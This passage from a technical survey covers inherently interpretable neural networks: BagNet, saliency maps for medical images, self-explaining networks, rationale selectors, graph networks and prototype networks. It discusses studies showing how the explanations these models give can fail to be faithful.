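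Restricting BagNet to small patches reduces its accuracy somewhat. With 33-pixel patches, BagNet's top five guesses included the right class for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs, and with 17-pixel patches for 80.5 per cent. Brendel and Bethge report 90.1 per cent for VGG-16. BagNet is also slower, processing about 155 images a second compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because it has to keep a finer grid.

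In return, its errors are easier to trace. For the tench, a large fish, the patches with the most evidence often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. For book jackets, they showed the lettering, which explains why the network confused them with printed T-shirts. An ordinary class activation map might highlight the same places, but it would not show that the fingers alone were responsible.

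The map also supports some exact predictions about changes to the photograph. Covering two areas more than 33 pixels apart changes a class score by the sum of the changes from covering each one alone. Covering one area changes only the cells whose patches overlap it, but, as with any class activation map, the map doesn't give those cells' new values.

BagNet ignores how the parts of an object fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that five separate wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. This matters less when the evidence is small and local, as in early diabetic retinopathy, where the first signs are tiny spots on the retina.

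Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, trained a BagNet for this disease with the same lasso penalty as SoftCAM. Its accuracy was 90.6 per cent, against 91.4 per cent for ResNet-50, but it fell further behind ResNet-50 on two other measures. Its area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones, was 0.904 against 0.935, and it detected 71 per cent of the diseased eyes against 77 per cent. Of the regions the BagNet highlighted, 94 per cent contained damage that ophthalmologists had marked, compared with 66 per cent for guided backpropagation on ResNet-50. The paper doesn't compare the BagNet with a class activation map.

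Djoumessi and colleagues also asked six ophthalmologists, three of them co-authors, to judge 60 retinal photographs under each of three conditions. The photographs were chosen to be difficult, and the model was correct on 75 per cent of them.

| Help from the model | Correct judgements | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 15.2 s |
| Prediction and confidence | 75.8% | 15.9 s |
| Prediction, confidence and boxes around suspicious patches | 78.6% | 11.7 s |

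Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction. The boxes mainly saved time, presumably because the doctors knew where to look first. On the photographs that the model got wrong, neither kind of help had a detectable effect on accuracy, so the boxes did no measurable harm but didn't help the doctors catch the errors.

Djoumessi and colleagues acknowledge that small patches are poorly suited to detecting diseases that affect large parts of the retina. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) therefore adds a transformer, a type of network that combines information from distant patches. As a result, we can probably be less certain than with BagNet about where the evidence in each cell came from.

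### Heat maps against radiologists

Adriel Saporta and colleagues found in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) that heat maps located findings on chest X-rays less accurately than radiologists did. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria repeated the comparison in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), using X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two networks of their own. For 520 findings, they checked whether the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area radiologists had outlined. It did for 57.5 per cent of the findings with a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and for 38.1 per cent with a vision transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, chose a point inside the area 88.8 per cent of the time.

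DenseNet-121 ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so its Grad-CAM map is the original class activation map without the negative values. Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients therefore can't have caused the misses. Some occurred because the network hadn't detected the finding. On a larger set of 827 outlined findings from the same hospital, the hit rate was 54.1 per cent overall but 68.7 per cent for those the network had detected.

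The remaining misses have two possible causes, which the hit rate can't distinguish. The network may have relied on something outside the outlined area, as Djoumessi and Berens suspected for the retinal photographs in their SoftCAM tests. Or the relevant pixels may lie inside the area while the enlarged map shows their effect elsewhere. Draelos and Carin accept overlap with an object only as a test of a model whose explanation is known to be exact. But class activation maps are exact only over cells, and radiologists draw their outlines on pixels, so a low overlap is ambiguous even as a test of the model.

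Chapagai and colleagues were more interested in whether a heat map can help a hospital detect that a particular prediction is wrong. They trained both networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, on 303,768 decisions per network. For each decision, they measured how strongly the heat was concentrated in the chest and added this measurement to an error detector based on the network's confidence. The detector's score for separating correct from false alarms is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For DenseNet-121, adding the heat measurement changed the score by +0.002 at the original hospital, −0.009 at Stanford and −0.023 in Hanoi.

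The heat maps didn't help identify false alarms because they looked as reasonable for false alarms as for correct ones. When a network wrongly reports pneumonia, it has usually found strong evidence for pneumonia in the chest, so the map highlights the chest in both cases. The network's confidence was more useful for identifying false alarms. In Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of DenseNet-121's alarms were false. Keeping the more confident half lowered this to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heat lowered it to 50.3 per cent.

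This test checked only whether the heat was in the chest, which is a crude measure, and no radiologists took part. A radiologist might notice heat on the wrong part of a lung, which the test would miss. But the ophthalmologists who saw BagNet's much more precise boxes were no better at catching the model's mistakes.

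## Networks trained to output their own reasons

The networks behind class activation maps are trained only to classify, and the maps are a by-product of their final layers. In other networks, developers design one part to output reasons and another to compute the prediction from them, so the prediction depends on the reasons as a decision tree's prediction depends on its tests. But the part that outputs the reasons is usually a neural network with access to the whole input, and its output may carry information that a reader can't see.

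### A sum whose weights depend on the input

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the products, so each product shows how far one feature raised or lowered the score. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, kept the sum but let a neural network compute new weights for every input. The score of their self-explaining neural network, or SENN, is:

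f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

The values h₁(x) to hₖ(x) are either the features themselves or a few concepts that another network computes from them, such as a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit. The explanation of a prediction is the list of these values with their weights, θ₁(x) to θₖ(x).

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted these explanations to be explicit, faithful and stable. People can understand an explicit explanation immediately. An explanation is faithful, in their sense, if the features it presents as important affect the prediction, and stable if similar inputs get similar explanations.

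An explanation can add up to the network's score without being faithful. Suppose the bank's network scores applicants for refusal on two features, late payments and open loans, and gives a score of 6 to an applicant with two late payments and one open loan. It could report a weight of 3 for late payments and 0 for open loans, since 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6, which would attribute the whole score to the late payments. It could also report weights of 1 and 4, since 1 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 6, which would attribute two thirds of the score to the open loan.

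Any network's score can be rewritten as a weighted sum of its inputs. The weight for late payments can be the score divided by the number of late payments, and the weight for open loans can be zero. The sum is then correct for every applicant with at least one late payment, but it always attributes the whole score to late payments. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that without further constraints their model is "surely no more interpretable than" any other deep network. Ji and colleagues make the same point about all networks that compute contributions explicitly.

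### The penalty on changing weights

The two sets of weights differ in what they imply about other applicants. If (3, 0) is right, a second open loan leaves the score at 6. If (1, 4) is right, it raises the score to 10. SENN's training therefore includes a penalty for weights that don't match how the score responds to small changes. When the explanation uses the features themselves, the penalty is:

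‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the features, and the bars stand for the length of the difference. Suppose that for applicants close to this one, the score is three times the number of late payments, so the gradient is (3, 0). The penalty is then 0 if the network reports the weights (3, 0), and √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5, if it reports (1, 4).

The same penalty keeps the weights nearly constant around each input. By the product rule, the gradient equals θ(x) plus Σ xᵢ∇θᵢ(x), a term that comes from changes in the weights. Subtracting θ(x) leaves only this second term, which is zero when the weights are constant. Near each input, the network then behaves like an ordinary linear model, and its weights can be interpreted the same way.

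When the network learns its own concepts, the penalty also allows for how fast each concept changes with the input. Training then minimises:

prediction error + λ × penalty + ξ × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error measures how badly another network rebuilds the input from the concepts. Minimizing this error encourages the concepts to keep the relevant information. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show people what a concept means by displaying the training images that activate it most.

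The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, SENN classified 99.11 per cent of the test images correctly without the penalty and 98.7 per cent with the strongest penalty tested. On the COMPAS data, it reached 82.02 per cent, compared with 78.54 per cent for logistic regression. These are easy or small problems for a neural network. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, SENN reached 78.56 per cent, which its designers consider normal for a network of its size, but Lin and colleagues' network had reached almost 90 per cent five years earlier.

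Faithfulness was tested by setting the weight of one feature or concept to zero, recording how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and comparing that drop with the importance the explanation had given the feature or concept. The model's score for a class is a sum, so removing a term changes the score by exactly that term. The test therefore checks this arithmetic more than it checks whether a concept means what its example images suggest.

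For stability, they searched around each input for the neighbour that gave the largest value of:

change in the weights ÷ change in the concepts

SENN did much better on this measure than LIME and the other post hoc methods tested. In one example, the penalty made the explanations more consistent for two defendants who differed only in race. But the measure counts only the weights as the explanation. If a tiny change to an image changes the concepts sharply, the denominator grows and the network looks more stable.

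### Changing the concepts but not the prediction

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked this part of the explanation. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST, then altered test images by at most 0.3 per pixel to bring the concept values close to those of a different digit while keeping the prediction the same.

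In the main example, an altered 9 still looked like a 9 and the network still classified it as one, but its concept values resembled those of a 2. Across the test set, altered images were typically closer in concept values to an image of another digit than ordinary images are to their nearest neighbour of the same digit, and the weights barely changed.

They also attacked an earlier network that compares each image with 15 stored examples. Its weights are the same for every input, so it gets a perfect score on SENN's measure of stability. Before the attack, one image of a 2 was at a distance of 0.23 from the nearest stored 2. After the attack, the closest stored example was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, but the network still predicted "2".

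Zheng and colleagues conclude that designers should make both the concepts and the weights stable. If a 9 and a 2 have almost the same concept values but different predictions, the difference must come from the weights. The network that computes the weights takes the whole image as input, and SENN's designers say they rely mainly on this network for the model's capacity. It could recognise the 9 without using the concepts, then produce weights that give "9" a high score for almost any concept values. The explanation would still list every number in the sum correctly, but the concepts would have had little effect on the decision.

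### Predicting from a few selected words

Another design, from *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), divides a text classifier into a selector, which reads the whole text and picks some of its words, and a predictor, which receives only those words. For a beer review that gave five stars for appearance, the selector might pick "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

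Nobody tells the selector which words to pick. The two parts learn together by minimising:

prediction error + λ₁ × number of selected words + λ₂ × number of breaks

A break is a place where the selection starts or stops, so the last term favours whole phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues tested the network on 994 beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer. For appearance, 96.3 per cent of the words the network selected came from the sentences marked for that aspect, compared with 80.6 per cent for a network that used attention weights.

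The selection seems faithful by construction, because the predictor never sees the other words. If the predictor had relied on the brewery's name, the selection would have to include it. A class activation map doesn't guarantee this for pixels. But Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola pointed out that this design shows which words the predictor uses but not how it uses them.

The selector, however, reads the whole text, and its choice of words can reveal the answer to the predictor. Suppose it selects the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The other words are blanked out but keep their places, so the predictor can tell which end of the review the word came from. It can then classify every review correctly without using the word's meaning. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes this example and a similar one in which the selector picks a full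 stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. Both selections are as short as possible and sufficient for a perfect prediction, so the training formula rewards them.

### One pixel that gives away the digit

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that the best solution is for the selector to encode the class in its choice of feature, whenever the features determine the class and there are at least as many features as classes. The selector then needs at most one feature per input. For example, MNIST images have 784 pixels and ten classes, so the selector can reserve one pixel for each digit. It selects the pixel reserved for 7 whenever the image shows a 7, even if that pixel is blank.

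To detect such codes, they trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel had an even chance of being hidden. Here the choice of visible pixels is random and says nothing about the digit, so the evaluator has to learn from the pixels' values. They then gave it the selections from four networks:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
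| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X selected a single pixel per image. Its own predictor was almost as accurate as a network that saw the whole image (97.8 per cent), but EVAL-X, given the same pixels, did little better than guessing. L2X was evidently encoding the digit in its choice of pixel.

Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X as a remedy. Its predictor learns from random selections, as EVAL-X does, and never adapts to the selector. Their control, BASE-X, is trained similarly, except that its selector and predictor learn together. Comparing the two therefore supports the idea that joint training causes the problem. REAL-X still lost seven points when evaluated with EVAL-X, perhaps because its selector had learned to exploit errors particular to its own predictor.

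They repeated the test on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. Using L2X's selections, its own predictor classified 75.0 per cent of the images correctly, but EVAL-X classified only 54.0 per cent correctly. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X came first with an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

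### Plausible words and hidden decisions

With text, these codes are harder to recognise because almost any selection contains some readable words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trained new networks to guess a model's decision from only the positions of its selected words. On film reviews, with Lei and colleagues' design, the guesses were right 69.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this shows only that the design allows the predictor to use the positions, not that it did.

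An explanation can mislead even when the predictor reads the selected words normally. In an invented review, someone finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. The selector might judge the review negative because of the word "Iran" but pass on only "disappointed", and the predictor would reach the same verdict. A reader would see a sensible reason and not learn that the selector had relied on "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg recommend that a model predict from the full text first and then look for words that support its decision. The selected words would then be evidence for the decision, without implying that the model had read only those words.

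Selections can also omit a feature that determines which other features matter. For patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin indicates whether the heart is injured. If it is, a heart scan may be the best predictor of survival; if not, a chest X-ray may be. A selector can use the troponin value to choose the image but pass on only the image, so the explanation omits the first step of the decision. In experiments on artificial data, REAL-X always selected the deciding feature, while L2X selected it in 24 to 62 per cent of cases.

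### Attempts to prevent the codes

As one remedy, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a second predictor that tries to classify the text from the words the selector leaves out, and penalises the selector when that predictor succeeds. A selector that signals the label by picking only the first or last word of a beer review would be penalised, because the remaining words still show whether the reviewer liked the beer.

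*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example of an omission this check misses. The example has three random yes-or-no features, a, b and c. The label matches a nine times out of ten when c is 1, and matches b just as often when c is 0. A selector shows only a when c is 1 and only b when c is 0. The two unselected features don't help predict the label, so the second predictor fails, even though the selector used c to choose between a and b without showing it.

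Their definition covers this case as well as the single pixels. A selection encodes the answer if:

p(label | values of the selected features) ≠ p(label | those values, and the fact that the selector chose them)

In the example, *a* alone matches the label 70 per cent of the time. The selector's choice of *a* also reveals that *c* is 1, and when *c* is 1, *a* matches the label 90 per cent of the time.

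EVAL-X can miss such cases too. Puli and colleagues prove that the selections with the best possible EVAL-X score never encode the answer. But if the selector may show only one feature, no selection reaches that score, and showing a or b scores higher than always showing c. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports two ways to pick words from film reviews that encode a prediction and still score well on EVAL-X.

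Puli and colleagues' test, STRIPE-X, ranks every selection that doesn't encode the answer above every one that does. It even ranks a selector that always shows a patient's hair colour, which encodes nothing, above one that encodes the answer slightly. A good STRIPE-X score therefore rules out encoding but doesn't show that an explanation is useful.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) explains how a code can develop by accident. Early in training, the selector may happen to pick full stops more often from positive reviews. The predictor then learns to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, which rewards the selector for picking more full stops from those reviews.

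In one experiment, researchers trained a predictor on random fragments containing 10 per cent of each beer review, and it classified about 95 per cent of the training reviews correctly. A predictor trained on full reviews classified only about 58 per cent correctly from the same fragments, so the fragments contained little information about the rating. The first predictor did poorly on new reviews, which suggests that it had memorised accidental patterns. The experiment shows how easily this first step happens, but not that the selector and predictor then develop a working code.

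Their remedy adds an attacker, a network that selects words from each review to make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select one from a negative review. The predictor learns to give even odds whenever it sees the attacker's selections. Attacks on beer reviews usually succeeded without this training, but succeeded only about half the time with it, which is close to chance.

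In all nine beer-review settings, the selections also more closely matched the words people had marked, by up to 9 points out of 100. This is weaker evidence than the attack rate, since agreement with people measures plausibility. The attack rate tests the predictor directly, though only against codes that this attacker can find.

### Graph networks that output a subgraph

Graph neural networks classify things made of nodes and links, such as molecules. Self-explainable versions use the same two-part design, in which an extractor picks out a small part of the graph and a classifier predicts from that subgraph. A chemist might hope the subgraph shows which atoms make a molecule toxic. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) found that these designs don't guarantee faithful explanations, and that faithfulness varied widely between datasets.

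Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, show how badly the explanations of self-explaining graph neural networks can fail. In one example, every graph contains red and blue nodes, exactly one green node and exactly one violet node. The correct class is "positive" if there are more blue nodes than red ones. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then output the violet node as the explanation if blue nodes outnumber red ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier predicts the class from that node's colour. The network is always right, but its explanation is a single node of a colour found in every graph. Swapping green and violet would give an equally accurate network with the opposite explanations.

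Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs can reach the lowest possible error with explanations of this kind. They also trained three designs on four datasets to output irrelevant nodes as explanations, such as background pixels for digits and punctuation for film reviews. In 11 of the 12 cases, the explanations closely matched the planted ones, and accuracy never fell by more than 2 percentage points. Someone could use this method to hide a network's reliance on a protected attribute such as race. Similar explanations appeared in networks that nobody had manipulated.

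Existing tests of faithfulness often missed the planted explanations. One test keeps the subgraph and replaces the rest of the graph with part of another graph. It rejected 99 per cent of the planted explanations for digits and molecules, but at most 14 per cent for film reviews and 3 per cent for the coloured graphs. Azzolin and colleagues' own test, EST, allows every kind of change to the rest of the graph. It rejected at least 94 per cent on the first two datasets, but only between 48 and 62 per cent on the other two.

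EST resembles the check for sufficient explanations in decision trees. The violet node determines the classifier's output but not the whole network's, because adding enough red nodes makes the extractor switch to green. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) calls subgraphs that merely reproduce the prediction "trivial explanations" and proposes adding a second channel that learns readable rules, which should suit a task like counting colours better than a subgraph does. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) examines another symptom, in which a network may give a different explanation when it runs again on its own subgraph.

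### The four questions for both designs

SENN's values and weights are part of the computation, and the weighted sum of the values accounts for the whole class score. But they don't show how two neural networks computed them from the input. The selected words are also part of the computation, but they account only for the predictor's step. If the selector has already made the decision, the explanation leaves out how it did so.

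Concept names are less reliable in SENN, where people have to guess each concept's meaning from a few example images. Zheng and colleagues' altered 9 shows how far a concept's values can depart from that meaning. A concept's value can also carry information beyond its name, which researchers call leakage. Readers don't have to guess what selected words mean, but they naturally assume that the predictor used the words' meaning, when it may have used their position.

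SENN's explanation gives the exact change in the score when one term is removed from the sum. It also predicts the effect of small changes to the input, to the extent that the penalty was effective. A selection also allows one exact prediction, that changing any unselected word after the selector has chosen will have no effect. Deleting an unselected word from the original review is a different intervention, because the selector runs again on the edited review and may choose other words.

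## Prototype networks that compare image parts

Prototype networks build parts of training images into the model itself, whereas SENN uses training images only to illustrate its concepts. A prototype is a stored representation of one part of a training image, and the network classifies a new image by comparing that image's parts with the prototypes. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known prototype network.

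### One bird, 49 patches and 2,000 prototypes

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and gave each species ten prototypes. The network classifies a photograph in five steps:

1. Its convolutional layers turn the 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of at least 128 numbers, which represents one patch of the photograph.
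2. A prototype is a list of the same length. The network computes the squared distance d² between each prototype and each cell by subtracting one list from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up.
3. It turns each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite when d² is zero.
4. For each prototype, it keeps the highest of the 49 similarities and ignores the rest.
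5. For each class, it multiplies the 2,000 remaining similarities by the class's weights and adds up the products. The total is the class score.

With ε = 0.0001, a cell at a squared distance of 0.1 from a prototype has a similarity of log(1.1 / 0.1001), or about 2.40. At a squared distance of 4, the similarity is log(5 / 4.0001), or about 0.22. A perfect match would score 9.21.

Suppose a small version of the network has two prototypes, a red breast for robins and a striped head for sparrows. In a new photograph, the cell closest to the red-breast prototype is at a squared distance of 0.1, and the cell closest to the striped-head prototype is at 4. These distances give similarity scores of 2.40 and 0.22. If each class's own prototype has a weight of 1 and the other class's prototype has a weight of −0.5, "robin" scores 2.40 − 0.5 × 0.22 = 2.29 and "sparrow" scores 0.22 − 0.5 × 2.40 = −0.98.

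For each prototype, the explanation shows the training patch beside the patch of the new photograph that best matches it. For a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues show the bird's head next to the head of another red-bellied woodpecker, with a similarity of 6.499, and its wing next to another wing, with a similarity of 4.392.

### Three stages of training

The first stage adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The weights in the last step stay fixed at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. Training minimises:

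prediction error + λ₁ × D(own) − λ₂ × D(other)

D(own) is the smallest squared distance between any cell of a training photograph and any prototype of its own species, averaged over all photographs. D(other) is the same average for prototypes of other species. The formula therefore rewards the network when every photograph has at least one cell close to a prototype of its own species and no cell close to a prototype of another species.

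At this point a prototype is only a list of numbers and may not correspond to any photograph. An earlier design used another network to draw a picture from each list, but the pictures were unrealistic for natural photographs. In the second stage, ProtoPNet instead replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from any training photograph of the same species, so a program can display a real photograph for each prototype.

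The replacement could change some predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class has a large enough lead in score. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a lead of more than 13.8 points even in the best case, so the theorem covers only confident predictions.

The third stage adjusts only the weights of the last step. It adds a lasso penalty that pushes the weights between a class and other classes' prototypes towards zero, so the network relies less on reasons such as "this is a robin because it doesn't look like a sparrow". In the small example, the scores would then become 2.40 and 0.22.

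On photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet's accuracy was close to that of ordinary networks with the same convolutional layers:

| Convolutional layers | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Adding up the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent, close to the best results at the time. But the combined network has 30 prototypes per species, so its explanations are three times as long.

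### What the viewer has to infer

The class score is exactly the weighted sum of the similarities, so anyone with the 2,000 similarities and the weights can recompute it. Each similarity depends only on the distance between two lists of numbers, which may be small because of the colour, the texture of the feathers or something people can't see. A viewer who sees two woodpecker heads side by side will probably conclude that the network matched them because of their red crowns, but neither the pictures nor the score can confirm this.

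*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) tries to explain why an image matches a prototype. The method changes one property of the image at a time, such as its hue, texture or contrast, and measures how much the similarity to each prototype changes. This can show that a match depends on colour, for example, but the explanation is post hoc.

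In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that image parts the network treats as similar can look very different to people. They changed photographs by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, too little for people to notice. In their examples, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach better than its head, yet the network still predicted the correct species. They also tried to move the match for any of the five best-matching prototypes to an arbitrary place in each of 200 photographs. They succeeded for 99.5 per cent of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34.

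Such changes rarely arise by chance, but a second experiment used strong JPEG compression, an ordinary kind of damage that leaves faint artefacts. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species and trained ProtoPNets on the mixture. A similar difference between classes might arise by accident if a hospital collected its images of one disease from a different machine. Accuracy was between 80 and 82 per cent on test photographs with the same compression, but between 45 and 50 per cent on the original photographs.

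Only the photographs of the compressed species differed between the two tests, so the whole drop in accuracy came from those species. Their accuracy must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points. The networks had evidently learned to use the compression artefacts, as an ordinary network might have. But ProtoPNet's explanations showed plausible pairs of bird parts and no sign of the artefacts.

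Both problems can be partly fixed by changing the training images. Compressing random training photographs of every species restored accuracy on the original photographs to 76–78 per cent and made the similarities more stable. Training on deliberately altered images cut the success rate of the head-to-stomach attack to 34 per cent for ResNet-18 and 27 per cent for ResNet-34, but it also lowered both models' accuracy on normal photographs by about 20 percentage points.

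### Boxes around the wrong pixels

ProtoPNet draws a box on the photograph by enlarging the 7 by 7 grid of similarities and enclosing the highest values. The box has the same weakness as an enlarged class activation map, because a cell's receptive field can extend far beyond it. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that ProtoPNet's published code computes the receptive field but never uses it.

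In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) test the box by altering only the pixels outside it to try to lower the similarity of the best-matching prototype. If the box enclosed everything that mattered, the similarity couldn't change, but in one example it fell by 75 per cent. As a remedy, they run each training photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the box hidden, and penalise differences between the two similarity maps.

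A misplaced box can also make a network look worse than it is. Xu-Darme and colleagues show an explanation in which the boxes seem to match one tree branch with another. More careful methods of tracing the similarity back to pixels show that the bird also contributed to the match. These methods identified the important pixels more faithfully in deletion tests and reduced the apparent reliance on backgrounds. They also make the picture a post hoc explanation of the similarity, which is itself built into the model.

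### Whether the pictures expose mistakes

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can use explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. They recruited 50 online participants for each study and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. When participants saw one ProtoPNet prediction at a time with its matched patches, they believed 73.2 per cent of the correct predictions but also 53.6 per cent of the wrong ones, so the explanations gave them only limited help in spotting mistakes.

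In the main task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the right one. With ProtoPNet, they chose correctly 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. The ProtoPNet study used only photographs that the network had classified correctly, so this result can't show whether people would notice an error. With Grad-CAM's heat maps, participants chose correctly 71.2 per cent of the time on correctly classified birds, although the heat maps explained a different network.

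Kim and colleagues also compared people's similarity ratings with the models' ratings. For ProtoTree, a related network that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, they found no statistically significant agreement. The ProtoPNet result is weaker evidence that the ratings differ, because one of the two correlations showed moderately strong agreement and the test may have been too small to confirm it.

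*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides the similarity values and sorts the prototypes by class, which isn't how the network reaches its prediction. The objection is fair, since Kim and colleagues tested a less complete explanation than the real one. But they had simplified it after pilot studies, and a full ProtoPNet explanation for one species has ten prototypes with source images, heat maps, similarities and weights. That much detail might overwhelm most users, though it might help a patient expert.

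### How many matches guarantee a prediction

ProtoPNet's display usually shows only the prototypes with the highest similarities. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show with an invented example that two images can have the same top match and opposite predictions. The network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins:

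| Prototype | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" | Similarity in image 1 | Similarity in image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Image 1 scores 47 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal". Image 2 scores 137 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so the network predicts "emperor". The best match in both images is the royal beak, with a similarity of 8.

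Soria and colleagues therefore look for a sufficient explanation made of similarities instead of input features. They start a list with the highest similarity. Every unlisted similarity must lie between zero and the lowest one listed. If the predicted class would win even with the least favourable values in that range, the list guarantees the prediction. Otherwise, they add the next highest similarity and check again.

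For image 1, the royal beak alone doesn't guarantee the prediction. The three prototypes that favour "emperor" could each have a similarity of 8 and the royal crest could have 0, which would give "emperor" 216 points and "royal" 120. Adding the emperor neck patch, whose similarity is 3, limits all the remaining similarities to 3. In the worst case "emperor" then scores 81 and "royal" 95, so the two matches together guarantee the prediction. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong species, but it belongs in the explanation because it rules out stronger evidence for that species from the remaining prototypes.

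Real networks need much longer lists to guarantee a prediction. For a ProtoPNet trained on the bird photographs, the average list had 239 similarities, with 217 for correct predictions and 352 for wrong ones. The average was about 25 for car models and 9 for handwritten digits. It exceeded ten on six of the seven datasets, so the top ten similarities usually don't guarantee the prediction.

These lists may be longer than necessary, because the check allows every combination of similarities within the limits, including combinations that no photograph could produce. A shorter list might be enough for all real photographs, but nobody has an efficient way to check that. Even a list a quarter as long would have about 60 pairs of patches for one bird.

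The length also depends on the network's design. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) compares ProtoPNet with two successors, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, on 22 measures and four image collections, and describes how their designs differ. ProtoPool lets several classes share a prototype, and it subtracts a prototype's average similarity over the image from its highest one, so a prototype that matches everywhere gets a low score. PIP-Net has no separate stored lists and treats the numbers in each cell directly as similarities.

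Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extended the formal method to these and other designs. On the bird photographs, adding the highest similarities one by one gave these results:

| Network | Accuracy | Average number of similarities needed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |

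PIP-Net has no negative weights and most of its weights are zero, so few unlisted prototypes can raise a rival class's score. But on photographs of cats and dogs, the same procedure needed more similarities for PIP-Net (131) than for ProtoPNet (99). None of the networks had gone through pruning, which removes unneeded prototypes and would shorten the lists.

### Repairs by the designers and others

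Chen, Rudin and several colleagues defend prototype networks by arguing that users can easily see what is wrong with them. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) argue that the main difficulty is fixing the faults, because removing a bad prototype used to require retraining the network, which might not work. Their method keeps the convolutional layers and prototypes fixed and approximates the Rashomon set of last-layer weights, meaning all the weights that fit the training data almost equally well. When a user rejects a prototype, the program finds weights in this set that don't use it, or reports that none exist.

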